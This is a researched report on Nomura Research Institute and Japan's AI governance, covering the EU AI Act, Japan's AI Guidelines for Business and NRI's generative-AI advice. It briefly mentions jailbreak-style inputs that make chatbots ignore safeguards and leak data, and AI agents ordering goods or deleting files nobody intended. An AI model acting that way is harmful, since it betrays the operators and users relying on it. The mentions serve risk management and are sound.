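# Nomura Research Institute on AI regulation and Japan's AI governance policy

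## Nomura Research Institute and Japan's approach to AI rules

Nomura Research Institute, Ltd. (NRI) is a Tokyo company that sells consulting and IT services, publishes research and carries out studies for the Japanese government. In 2022 it wrote a survey of foreign AI legislation for the economy ministry. It has also written advice for companies on AI rules and commentary related to the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's first law specific to AI.

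Japan has regulated AI lightly for an economy of its size. Ministries have issued voluntary guidelines for companies, and older laws, such as those on road traffic, medicine and personal data, have dealt with concrete harms. In November 2026 the government set out plans to add penalties.

### How NRI earns its money

The first company of that name opened in 1965 as what NRI calls Japan's first private comprehensive think tank. In 1988 it merged with Nomura Computer Systems, which had run shared systems for securities firms since 1966, and most of the income now comes from the computing side. According to Nomura Research Institute's *有価証券報告書* (2025), its annual securities report, revenue in the year to March 2025 came to 764.8 billion yen. Systems and shared platforms for brokers, insurers and banks brought in 366.6 billion of that, or 48 per cent. IT work for retailers, manufacturers, service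 companies and public bodies added 266.8 billion, and data centres, networks and security services 67.7 billion. The consulting segment, which handles policy proposals and business strategy, earned 60.3 billion, about 8 per cent. (That figure understates how much advice NRI sells, because many systems consultants sit in the other segments. By type of service, consulting made up 23 per cent of revenue.)

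Nomura Research Institute's revenue grew to 814.7 billion yen in the year to March 2026, but its profit fell from 93.8 billion yen to 15.3 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nomura Research Institute Ltd reveals fall in full year bottom line*.

The name causes confusion with Nomura Holdings, the financial group that owns the brokerage Nomura Securities. Nomura Holdings is NRI's largest shareholder, with 23.0 per cent of the votes in March 2025 (2.8 points of them held indirectly), and it accounted for 10.0 per cent of NRI's sales. NRI reports that no one on its board holds a post at Nomura Holdings, but it lists the stake as a business risk because Nomura Holdings might vote against the interests of other shareholders. The two companies deal with each other at arm's length, according to Morningstar's investor profile, *Nomura Research Institute Ltd*. A paper from Nomura Holdings or Nomura Securities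 is therefore not evidence of NRI's views.

### Who writes about AI rules, and in what form

NRI has no single department for AI regulation. Its consultants, about 1,700 of 16,700 employees, carry out studies for ministries and advise companies. Financial research departments follow rules that affect banks and securities firms. NRI SecureTechnologies, a wholly owned subsidiary founded in 2000, sells information security services and approaches AI rules from a security perspective. Staff economists write policy columns. NRI also has a policy research centre, but AI rules do not seem to have been among its main subjects. The social policy research that NRI described for the year to March 2025 covered childcare, digital services in local government, decarbonisation and the income thresholds that discourage part-time workers from working longer hours. NRI mentioned AI as a technology to study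 and sell. This may be why its output on AI rules is so scattered.

A commissioned government study can be very good evidence of what a foreign law provided on the study's closing date, because readers can check it against the law itself. It is weaker evidence of what Japan ought to do, because the ministry chose the questions and may have had a policy in mind when it did.

A journal interview records one person's judgement, and if NRI's journal interviews an outside specialist, the opinions are the guest's, not the company's. Surveys are better evidence of what people think, provided that NRI discloses whom it asked, when, and how it worded the questions, but a majority in favour of stricter rules does not show that those rules would work. Columns are signed opinion, usually written within days of an event. They are useful for their arguments and for showing how an informed observer read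 the news, but they are a poor source for the details of a law. None of these necessarily represents the view of NRI as a whole.

### What NRI sells, and to whom

NRI has several commercial interests in the subject. In September 2024, Nomura Research Institute (2024) announced a financial AI platform for launch in the first half of 2025. Language models would run in NRI's own data centres, with a separate environment for each financial institution, so that customer data stay in Japan and under Japanese rules. NRI chose Cohere's Command R+ model and planned to run it on Oracle's cloud technology. The platform was intended for sales support, compliance work and back-office operations. NRI's case for the product included the growing regulatory requirements on financial firms.

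A second example, less related to finance, is the AI Co-Creation Model that Nomura Research Institute (2025) presented in August 2025. NRI works with Microsoft Japan and several smaller AI firms to help Japanese companies adopt generative AI. Clients begin by automating single tasks, then move on to whole processes and customer service, and finally rework their business model. NRI set a target of 100 such projects within three years and planned to train 500 of its staff for them.

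NRI's customers also include government ministries. The company history in its securities report lists Cabinet Office commissions from 2000 and 2001, and NRI attributed a 19 per cent rise in consulting revenue in the year to March 2025 to strong demand from public and private clients. AI rules also affect NRI directly. It has its own AI policy, which it connects with human rights risks, and it says new legislation could hurt its business.

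These interests can conflict. Complicated rules create work for consultants, but strict ones might make a bank put off buying an AI system. It may also be awkward to tell a client ministry that has committed itself to guidelines that they are failing. It would therefore be hard to predict from NRI's accounts alone whether its staff would favour more regulation or less, and nothing in the accounts makes any particular finding wrong. Readers have little reason to doubt a summary of a foreign statute, since the statute is public, but more reason to doubt a recommendation that every company should set up an AI governance programme, because NRI sells that kind of help.

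### Soft law, hard law and the older statutes

Soft law is guidance that no court or regulator can enforce directly. An example is Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries first issued in April 2024. A company that disregards them does not break the law just by doing so. Hard law, such as the EU AI Act, consists of binding rules backed by orders, fines or other penalties.

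In practice, the two approaches differ in when the state can step in. Under the European regulation, a provider of a high-risk AI system can face enforcement for failing to set up a risk management system, even if nobody has been harmed. In Japan, enforcement depends on whether a harmful outcome has occurred, according to *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Penalties then come from existing laws, such as those on personal information, copyright or safety. The AI Promotion Act is a statute passed by parliament, but it is not hard law in this sense because it sets no penalty for companies that disregard it.

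In *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), Tagui Ichikawa, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, gives most weight to culture in explaining Japan's approach. Ichikawa argues that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about a future AI that could threaten humanity, and so never pressed for strict rules in advance. The paper attributes this to religion, since Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people and objects, and to popular culture, where robots tend to be friends. It provides no opinion data, and culture cannot easily explain why the government turned towards binding duties less than eighteen months after the paper appeared.

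Ichikawa's other reasons look sturdier. Precautionary regulation is difficult to enact within the Japanese legal system. Statutes are slow to change, which is a drawback for a government whose main aim is innovation. And most Japanese businesses comply with official guidance anyway, out of a long habit of cooperation between ministries and industry, so that a guideline achieves more there than it might elsewhere. Ichikawa is frank about where this stops working: guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and people with bad intentions ignore them. (CSIS published this paper as well, with support from the Japanese government, which makes the frankness more useful.)

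Governance appears to have been a low priority in Japan's AI Strategy 2022. According to Ichikawa, it was the subject of 2.5 per cent of the sentences, compared with 24 per cent in Britain's 2021 national strategy and 65 per cent in the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. The comparison with the white paper is not quite fair, because that document was largely a plan for regulation, but the gap with Britain is still striking.

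Older statutes cover the rest, and the government has had to change many of them. Legal reform allowed unmanned vehicles on public roads in 2020. Since 2021 officials have also been revising what they call analog regulations, which require a person to inspect something by eye or be present on site. By the end of May 2025 they had revised 7,983 of 8,162 such provisions, CSIS reports. The revisions made clear that an AI system may replace the human inspector, but not which systems are good enough or who is liable if a malfunction leads a company to break a safety rule. Until those questions are settled, many firms will probably keep their human inspectors.

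### Agile governance

Japanese policy papers and commentary on them use the term "agile governance" for rules that are revised repeatedly as evidence comes in, with companies and other outsiders taking part. This differs from a law that tries to foresee the risks and fix the duties at the start. The economy ministry, METI, moved in this direction in 2021, using the related term "governance innovation", and its January 2022 guidelines confirmed that the approach relied on voluntary effort.

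CSIS describes the method as a plan-do-check-act cycle, a term from quality management, and considers the AI Promotion Act its clearest example. The government draws up a plan, which agencies, researchers and companies put into practice. Officials then collect information on how people are using AI and analyse cases where it has infringed someone's rights. They use the findings to amend the plan, the guidelines or the law, or to advise particular companies.

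Officials who cannot tell that a guideline has failed have no reason to revise it, and Ichikawa doubts that the state has enough people who can tell. The government's AI expertise is mainly in METI and the communications ministry (MIC), and even there it is limited. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates strategy, borrows staff from both on short transfers, and lifetime employment in the civil service leaves few openings for outside specialists. This shortage of expertise may be one reason ministries buy studies from firms like NRI, though Ichikawa does not draw that connection.

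### From the 2019 principles to late 2026

In February 2024 a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have imposed binding notification and reporting duties on companies that work with advanced AI systems. According to Ichikawa, the motive was less to address risks inside Japan than to avoid criticism abroad for inadequate legislation. The 2025 act did not include such duties.

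On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group presented a first draft of safety duties for companies whose AI exceeds a certain performance level, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend Japan's AI law and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

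Meanwhile, other officials were working to loosen rules. According to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council had begun to discuss regulations that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027. On 5 December, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws and rules so that people can use AI more widely. This review need not conflict with the new duties for suppliers of powerful models, since it mostly concerns those who want to use AI.

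| Date | Instrument | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Non-binding principles from the Cabinet Office | Ichikawa |
| June 2019 | AI Strategy 2019 | Government plan for research and skills | Ichikawa |
| August 2019 | AI Utilization Guidelines | MIC guidance on the use of AI | Ichikawa |
| July 2021 | AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1 | METI report pointing towards non-binding guidelines | Ichikawa |
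| January 2022 | Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1 | METI guidance for companies on putting the principles into practice | Ichikawa |
| April 2022 | AI Strategy 2022 | Revised plan with a focus on deployment | Ichikawa |
| May 2023 | Tentative Summary of AI Issues | First official response to the risks of generative AI | Ichikawa |
| 2023 | Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct | Voluntary G7 code from Japan's presidency | Ichikawa |
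| April 2024 | AI Guidelines for Business Ver. 1.0 | Single set of MIC and METI guidelines in place of earlier ones | Ichikawa |
| March 2025 | AI Guidelines for Business Ver. 1.1 | Revised edition | Ichikawa |
| May 2025 | AI Promotion Act | First AI-specific law, without penalties; in full force from 1 September 2025 | CSIS |
| November 2026 | Outline of a bill to amend the act | Proposal for stronger state powers and penalties | Tuoi Tre News |
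| December 2026 | Review of more than 16,000 laws and rules | Plan to remove legal obstacles to the use of AI | Ziegler |

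## The 2022 survey of foreign AI rules and the EU AI Act

On 18 March 2022 Nomura Research Institute delivered a 238-page report to METI on European rules that affect the flow of data. Only part of it concerns AI. At the G20 summit in Osaka, Japan had proposed "data free flow with trust", meaning that data should cross borders freely as long as governments protect privacy and security. The ministry wanted background for talks with European countries that had no agreement with Japan on the subject. On AI, it mainly wanted to know whether any law required companies to disclose source code, and what governments were doing to make more data available. These questions were sensible for trade negotiators but left out most of what a company would want to know about AI regulation.

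### Countries and method

The survey covered France, Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Switzerland. NRI first described the rules on personal data, on keeping data within a country, on government access to data, and on AI. It then listed industry associations and companies, worked out how the rules might affect Japanese firms, and collected comments from the press and experts. It relied mostly on published documents but also held some interviews with data protection lawyers. The report lists no individual author, but its pages on transfers of personal data adapt an article by Shota Watanabe.

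To see which Japanese firms were exposed, NRI took 2,138 companies in the five countries from a business directory and kept 783 in eight industries, including manufacturing, finance and health care. Germany had 389 of them, and 58 per cent of those were manufacturers. In the Netherlands finance was the largest group, with 33 per cent. (The difference matters for the AI Act, which has separate timetables for AI built into a regulated product and AI that scores a loan applicant.)

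### AI policy in the five countries

The AI part begins on page 99 and takes up almost sixty pages, 55 of which describe national strategies. Nomura Research Institute based these descriptions on a single source, the European Commission's 2021 review of national AI strategies, and used the same headings for each country: skills, research, regulation, infrastructure, climate, the pandemic and monitoring. France planned to spend 1.5 billion euros on AI by the end of 2022. Germany had raised its plan from 3 billion to 5 billion euros by 2025. Switzerland did not intend to publish a national AI strategy and preferred laws that don't single out a particular technology.

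This Japanese digest is convenient for a busy official but doesn't replace the original. In it, NRI mistakenly wrote that a Dutch investment plan of up to 276 million euros was meant to benefit the German economy, and gave two different dates for the report of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, October 2019 and December 2019.

The main legal finding was that none of the five countries had yet regulated AI as such. They had principles on matters such as transparency, and scattered provisions such as the rule on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

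### Source code and the draft EU regulation

The European Commission proposed what became the EU AI Act in April 2021, eleven months before NRI finished its survey. In two pages on the proposal, NRI explained that it banned some kinds of AI and regulated others according to risk. NRI said that many analyses of the substance already existed and that the survey would "not go into detail here".

The survey examined Article 64 of the draft EU AI Act, which gave the national authorities enforcing the regulation full access, including by remote connection, to the data a provider had used to train, validate and test a system. They could also obtain source code, on a reasoned request, if they needed it to check that a high-risk system met the requirements.

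NRI thought the power might extend to data and code held outside the EU. In its account, the authority would order the group's European subsidiary, under threat of a penalty, to retrieve whatever it controlled abroad and hand it over. Officials would not connect to a server in Japan themselves, and they could not compel a foreign company directly. A lawyer whom NRI interviewed doubted that authorities would often seek data held abroad, because some of them were quite small and a demand could lead to a dispute with the country concerned.

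The chapter on effects on companies, from page 195, is less careful. Nomura Research Institute listed disclosure of source code among the measures that could greatly affect Japanese firms in all four EU countries, in nearly the same words each time. For France and Germany it also listed cloud computing rules, because a firm might have to move its systems to an approved European provider. For the Netherlands and Czechia it listed only disclosure. The summary tables state that the draft contains a duty to disclose source code, but they omit the lawyer's doubts and the condition that the authority must need the code. The chapter does not estimate costs or how many of the 783 companies had any AI that would count as high-risk. An official who read only these pages would probably have thought the danger greater than NRI's research suggested.

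The last part, from page 207, sets out press and expert opinion on eight measures, with NRI's forecast for each. The only opinion on the AI proposal comes from Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation. Keidanren objected that source code is a core asset and that contracts or national security may prevent a company from disclosing it. It added that customers might avoid AI for fear that their data would reach the authorities. It argued that officials should first ask a company to explain itself if suspicions arose. It also noted that the economic partnership agreement between Japan and the EU prohibits demands for access to source code, and asked the EU to show how the draft was consistent with the agreement.

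NRI predicted that the provision was unlikely to change, but did not say whether Keidanren was right about the agreement. It based the prediction on an expert report in Germany, a leading member state, that had called for similar powers. This was weak evidence, because the passage NRI reproduced from the German report is about inspecting systems and testing how their outputs vary with their inputs, and does not mention source code.

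The prediction was half right. The adopted Act keeps the power, but Article 74 lets an authority demand source code only if testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient. This limit gives Keidanren some of what it wanted.

These forecasts are the closest the report comes to advice. It has no chapter of recommendations, and NRI did not suggest that Japan should copy or avoid the European approach, so citing the report as NRI's verdict on the AI Act would misrepresent it.

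### The Act as adopted

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy duties. They include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. At the third level, providers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine and label synthetic content. The Act places no specific duties on the remaining systems, which are the majority.

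For a high-risk system most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15 the provider must

- run a risk management process throughout the system's life
- check that the training data are relevant and representative
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- give users adequate instructions
- design the system so that a person can oversee it
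- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also assess the system's conformity before sale, register many types of system in an EU database, and report serious incidents afterwards. Deployers, the Act's term for companies that use such a system, have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs.

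The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable, explains that the Council and Parliament added this chapter after the Commission's draft, so NRI could not have described these rules from the draft.

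NRI could have described the Act's territorial reach. The law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* that the Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems. The Act therefore applies to a Tokyo firm that uses AI on servers in Japan to rank job applicants for a French client, even if it sends only the ranking to Paris. Non-EU providers of high-risk systems must also appoint a representative in the EU. The 2021 draft already contained these rules. They mattered more to most Japanese companies than the access powers NRI concentrated on, because they determine whether a company has any duties under the Act.

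### What a breach can cost

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines for prohibited practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties at 15 million euros or 3 per cent. The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which it is the lower. The 2021 draft had proposed 6 per cent for prohibited practices and 4 per cent for most other breaches.

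A Japanese manufacturer with worldwide turnover of 1 trillion yen, for example, could be fined up to 70 billion yen for a prohibited practice and up to 30 billion for breaching the high-risk duties. These limits are percentages of turnover, and they far exceed the fixed sums of 35 million and 15 million euros, which are about 6 billion and 2.6 billion yen at an assumed rate of 170 yen to the euro. For both types of violation, the percentage and the fixed sum are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros, or 85 billion yen.

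These are maximum fines, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The usual cost of the Act will be compliance. Mills cites a Commission estimate of 23,850 to 40,400 euros per system for certain high-risk systems. That is a small cost for a company with one product, but the total becomes substantial for a group with several hundred.

### The delay and the timetable in late 2026

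The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing them. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The German law firm Heuking (2026) pointed out that the EU had amended the Act before its central obligations applied.

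The Commission had wanted to link the new start date to the completion of technical standards, with a final deadline in case they were late. The adopted regulation has fixed dates instead.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; most of the rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
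| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibition; marking of synthetic content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products |

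The new prohibition covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission counts this as one prohibited practice, while Heuking counts it as two. The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A Japanese company with business in Europe therefore already has binding duties, though the most expensive ones do not apply yet. If its German factory uses software to read workers' emotions, it has probably been breaking the law since February 2025, unless the purpose is medical or related to safety. If it offers a chatbot to European customers, the transparency rules apply, and fines for breaching them are also subject to the 3 per cent ceiling. But its Dutch finance subsidiary has until December 2027 to make a credit-scoring system comply. The National Law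 Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

Missing standards were one of the reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so firms want the standards before they redesign anything. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The rest were still in preparation.

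Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the reform's changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She has a point about high-risk systems, since the reform postpones the main obligations without making them much lighter. A company that found them unworkable in 2025 will probably still find them unworkable in 2027.

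There is no known advice from NRI or NRI SecureTechnologies on how Japanese companies should comply with the final EU AI Act.

### Does the EU set the standard for Japanese exporters?

The claim that EU rules affect Japanese companies can mean that they must follow those rules for what they sell in Europe, which is true of any product law. It can also mean that companies will follow EU rules everywhere, because one worldwide system is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this second effect the Brussels effect.

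Nomura Research Institute noted in 2022 that Rakuten, the education company Kumon and Internet Initiative Japan had obtained European approval for binding corporate rules, under which a corporate group handles data from Europe according to one policy. It added that the procedure was complicated and likely to suit only groups that often transfer data internally, so even the GDPR did not lead every company to adopt a single system.

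The case is weaker for AI so far. A company cannot build its worldwide product to an unfinished European standard, and one that had prepared for August 2026 might have spent less by waiting. Separate versions may also be easier to maintain than in data protection. A recruitment tool can keep detailed logs only for European clients, whereas a large language model is expensive to train twice. The effect should therefore be strongest for general-purpose models, where the duties already apply, but few Japanese companies sell such models in Europe.

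Manufacturers made up about half of the 783 companies in NRI's 2022 list, and AI in regulated products has the Act's latest deadline. Many of the manufacturers in Germany and Czechia supply the car industry, and for vehicles the Act leaves most requirements to the EU's separate type-approval rules. Because of the delay, the claim that Brussels sets the standard cannot be tested properly for high-risk AI before 2028, when it should be possible to see whether Japanese firms apply the European procedures to what they sell in Japan.

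## Voluntary rules and NRI's advice to companies

Companies that build, sell or use AI in Japan work mainly with the AI Guidelines for Business. The current edition is version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026 (MIC and METI [総務省・経済産業省], *AI事業者ガイドライン*, 2026). The ministries chose soft law because legislation tends to lag behind the technology, detailed rules might hold back innovation, and Japan's ageing population means it needs AI to make up for missing workers. NRI's main advice to companies on generative AI dates from October 2023, six months before the first edition of the guidelines.

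### What the guidelines ask of a company

The ministries distinguish three roles. A developer builds AI models and systems, which includes collecting data and training. A provider builds an AI system into a product or service and supplies it to others. A business user uses that system or service in its work. Public bodies can also hold these roles, but consumers and suppliers of data do not. One company can hold several roles. The annex, 総務省's *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), gives the example of convenience stores without cashiers. An outside firm develops the image recognition, the store chain provides it, and each shop is a business user. The shopper has no duties under the guidelines, but the companies have some towards the shopper.

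Ten principles apply to all three roles. Seven concern a company's own conduct: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three are education, fair competition and innovation, which companies should support with the rest of society. Some of the guidance is specific. Companies should not build systems meant to unfairly manipulate people's decisions or emotions, should keep logs that help trace the cause of an accident, and should name a person responsible for accountability. Other parts are little more than general aims, and the principle on fair competition is a single sentence.

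Transparency under the guidelines does not necessarily include disclosing algorithms or source code, and companies may protect their trade secrets. Keidanren, which had objected to source code access in the draft EU AI Act, has little reason to worry about the guidelines on this point.

A company puts the principles into practice through a cycle of five stages:

1. Analyse the system's benefits and risks, public attitudes to it, and the company's own experience with AI.
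2. Decide whether to go ahead and, if so, set goals, for example in an AI policy.
3. Design a management system to reach them.
4. Run it, and explain the goals and results to the people affected.
5. Evaluate whether it works, and improve it.

When the law or the technology changes, the company goes back to the analysis. This is agile governance applied to a single firm, and the ministries make top management responsible for it. They want companies to match their effort to the risk and to their resources. The annex comes with checklists and worksheets, but no company has to do everything in them, which is sensible for a small firm but makes it hard to show that any company has failed to follow the guidelines.

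### AI agents in version 1.2

The ministries mentioned AI agents in the annex of version 1.1. Version 1.2 defines them in the main text as AI systems that sense their environment and act with at least limited autonomy to achieve a particular goal. It also defines physical AI, which takes in sensor data and acts on the world through motors and similar devices, as a warehouse robot does.

The annex has examples of both. One agent suggests a holiday destination, checks for free seats and books the flight. Another manages sales leads, arranges meetings and answers customers' enquiries around the clock. 総務省 warns that an agent may order goods or delete files when nobody intended it to, and that a system with more inputs and outside connections gives attackers more ways in. A footnote adds that as agents become more autonomous, humans alone may be too slow to monitor their interactions, and AI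 systems may have to monitor one another.

These are useful warnings, but the main text sets no separate duties for agents under any of the three roles. A provider has to work out from the general principles which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. Given how quickly companies have adopted agents, this is probably the largest gap in the new edition.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

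The guidelines also refer companies to the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began after its 2023 summit in Japan. In December 2023 the G7 agreed a package that included guiding principles and a code of conduct. The principles set out eleven general aims for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and the code describes the corresponding actions. A parallel set of principles for everyone involved with AI adds a twelfth aim, to promote responsible use.

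The code is more concrete than most of the Japanese guidelines. Under the code, developers should test before release whether a system could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, has offensive cyber capabilities, or can copy itself. They should also publish a report on each significant new release, restrict access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and, where feasible, use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content.

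Version 1.2 is softer on this point than version 1.1, under which developers of advanced systems "should comply" with the code. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry now call it desirable for those developers to refer to it. Providers and business users of advanced systems were similarly told to comply under version 1.1, in some cases only as far as appropriate. Version 1.2 covers more companies with a weaker request, that all AI actors act in line with the principles.

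The third part of the process is a reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025. An organisation answers a questionnaire about how it follows the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. A guide for companies, 総務省's *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), sets out the questionnaire's seven sections.

| Section | What an organisation reports |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How it classifies, tests for and assesses risks |
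| Risk management and information security | How it reduces risks, protects data and handles vulnerabilities |
| Transparency reporting | What it publishes about abilities, limits and data sources |
| Governance and incident management | Its policies, staff training and records of incidents |
| Content authentication and provenance | How people can tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
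| Research and investment | Its work on safety and on reducing social risks |
| Human and global interests | Its projects on matters such as digital literacy and the environment |

Participation is modest. According to 東京カレッジ's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), 24 organisations in eight countries had published reports by December 2025, and Japan had more participating companies than any other country. By 1 May 2026 the total had risen to 25, and Japan led narrowly with nine organisations to the United States' seven.

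The OECD introduced version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It keeps the seven sections but replaces some of the free text with tick-box answers, partly to attract smaller firms. By the launch, 57 organisations had said they would take part. By the end of September the OECD had received 31 reports, according to Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo's *Inside AI risk management* (2026). Adding these to the earlier 25 could count some organisations twice, because they may report again under the new version. The OECD will analyse reports received by 15 January 2027.

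Nomura Research Institute (NRI) was not among the 25 organisations on MIC's May 2026 list, which included its competitors NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NTT. It was also not among those that pledged at the launch to use version 2.0. It is unconfirmed whether NRI has filed since. NRI has no duty to report, and the code is aimed at developers of advanced models, whereas NRI's financial platform was to run on another company's model. But MIC and METI point out that providers can answer most of the questions too. Because NRI advises others on managing AI risks, it would have something to gain from publishing its own answers.

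### NRI's advice on generative AI

Of NRI's publications for companies, *The Looming Security Risks of Generative AI, and the Responses Required of Companies* comes closest to a set of instructions. It presents an October 2023 interview with Masafumi Yamaguchi, who headed a security consulting department at the subsidiary NRI SecureTechnologies. The views are Yamaguchi's, but he spoke as a specialist within the group, so it is fair to call them NRI advice, though not company policy.

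Yamaguchi concentrated on three risks. Attackers can word their input so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards, and may get confidential information out of it. Criminals can use fake images, video and voices to spread false information or defeat biometric checks. Employees may type company secrets into a public service, which may use them for training and reveal them to others. He added that some developers were using AI-generated code and configuration files without changing them, which also creates security problems.

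He advised companies that use such services to decide first whether to allow AI at all. Before adopting a service, they should assess its security risks, drawing on past cases of damage, and write rules for its use. They should then train employees, inform business partners, find out where the service stores their input and how to have it deleted, and write an operations manual. After that, they should audit the rules regularly. He thought established services were probably safer for the time being than a company's own security measures, because few companies had the know-how or the money.

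He argued that companies supplying AI services should keep track of new attack methods, prepare countermeasures, strengthen voice and biometric authentication, and warn customers what may happen to confidential information they enter. The companies could also offer business customers a dedicated connection that keeps those customers' input out of training.

Most of this is still sound, especially the questions about stored data, but some of the legal background is out of date. Yamaguchi described two European proposals on liability for AI. The EU adopted one, the revised Product Liability Directive, in 2024, and the Commission abandoned the other in 2025. He also described a 2023 open letter as a call to pause the development of GPT-4, but GPT-4 was already on sale, and the signatories wanted a pause on more powerful systems. NRI SecureTechnologies could carry out most of his steps for a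 fee, and he did not discuss which steps a small company could skip.

The second interview, between Takuro Okada and NRI senior researcher Yohei Kaneko, appeared in August 2024. Okada is the representative director of the Financial Data Utilizing Association, an outside body that had just published a handbook on generative AI for financial institutions. He discussed the handbook's purpose and plans for later editions, and his opinions are his own. NRI contributed the introduction, in which it expects large benefits across the financial sector. NRI announced its financial AI platform the following month.

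The handbook belongs to the association, so its recommendations are not NRI's either. It deals with risks by use case, which is a good method for a bank because an AI that summarises internal minutes and one that answers customers can need very different precautions, even if they run on the same model. Yamaguchi's advice, by contrast, is much the same for every use.

### A bank's customer-service chatbot

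Suppose a regional bank wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about accounts, fees and loans. It pays for access to an American company's language model, and its own IT department connects the model to the bank's documents.

The bank first has to work out which company has which role. The American company is the developer. The bank is the provider, because it offers the chatbot to the public, and it is also a business user if its call centre staff use the same system to look up answers. If it bought the chatbot as a finished service, the vendor would take over much of the provider's work, including day-to-day operation. Yamaguchi distinguished only between companies that use AI services and companies that provide them, and the bank does both.

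The next step is to analyze the risks. Yamaguchi's list is helpful on attacks and leaks, but it leaves out the most ordinary failure, in which the chatbot confidently gives a customer a wrong answer. If it misstates the charge for repaying a loan early, the customer may lose money even though there was no attack or leak. The annex to the guidelines covers such errors, as well as biased and inconsistent answers.

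The bank then decides whether the benefits justify the risks and sets its goals. It might let the chatbot explain loan products but never tell anyone whether they qualify, and require that complaints always go to a person. Yamaguchi would also want rules about use at this point, but his concern is what people type in, so the bank has to decide for itself what the chatbot may tell customers.

In the design stage, the guidelines recommend that the bank, as provider, limit harmful output with technical safeguards, restrict access to personal data, and check that it is using the model as the developer intended. It should also document how the system works and write terms of service. The main text calls for reasonable security measures, and NRI's Yamaguchi adds that the bank should find out where customers' questions end up and how to delete them. He also suggests a connection that keeps the questions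 out of training. His warning about fake voices matters to a bank that identifies customers by voice on the telephone, even though the chatbot handles only text. For technical guidance, the bank can use MIC's March 2026 guideline on securing language models, which covers attacks through crafted input.

Once the chatbot is running, the bank should tell customers that they are dealing with AI, what it can and cannot do, and what to be careful about when entering personal information. The bank also needs a contact point for questions and a plan for incidents. Yamaguchi's operations manual and staff training are well suited to this stage.

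For the evaluation, the guidelines call for regular checks of the chatbot's input, output and reasons for its answers. If the bank finds bias, it should press the developer to examine the model. Yamaguchi recommended regular audits of the rules on use. These would show whether employees follow the rules but would not detect wrong answers to customers, so the bank also needs to test samples of the chatbot's answers against its price list.

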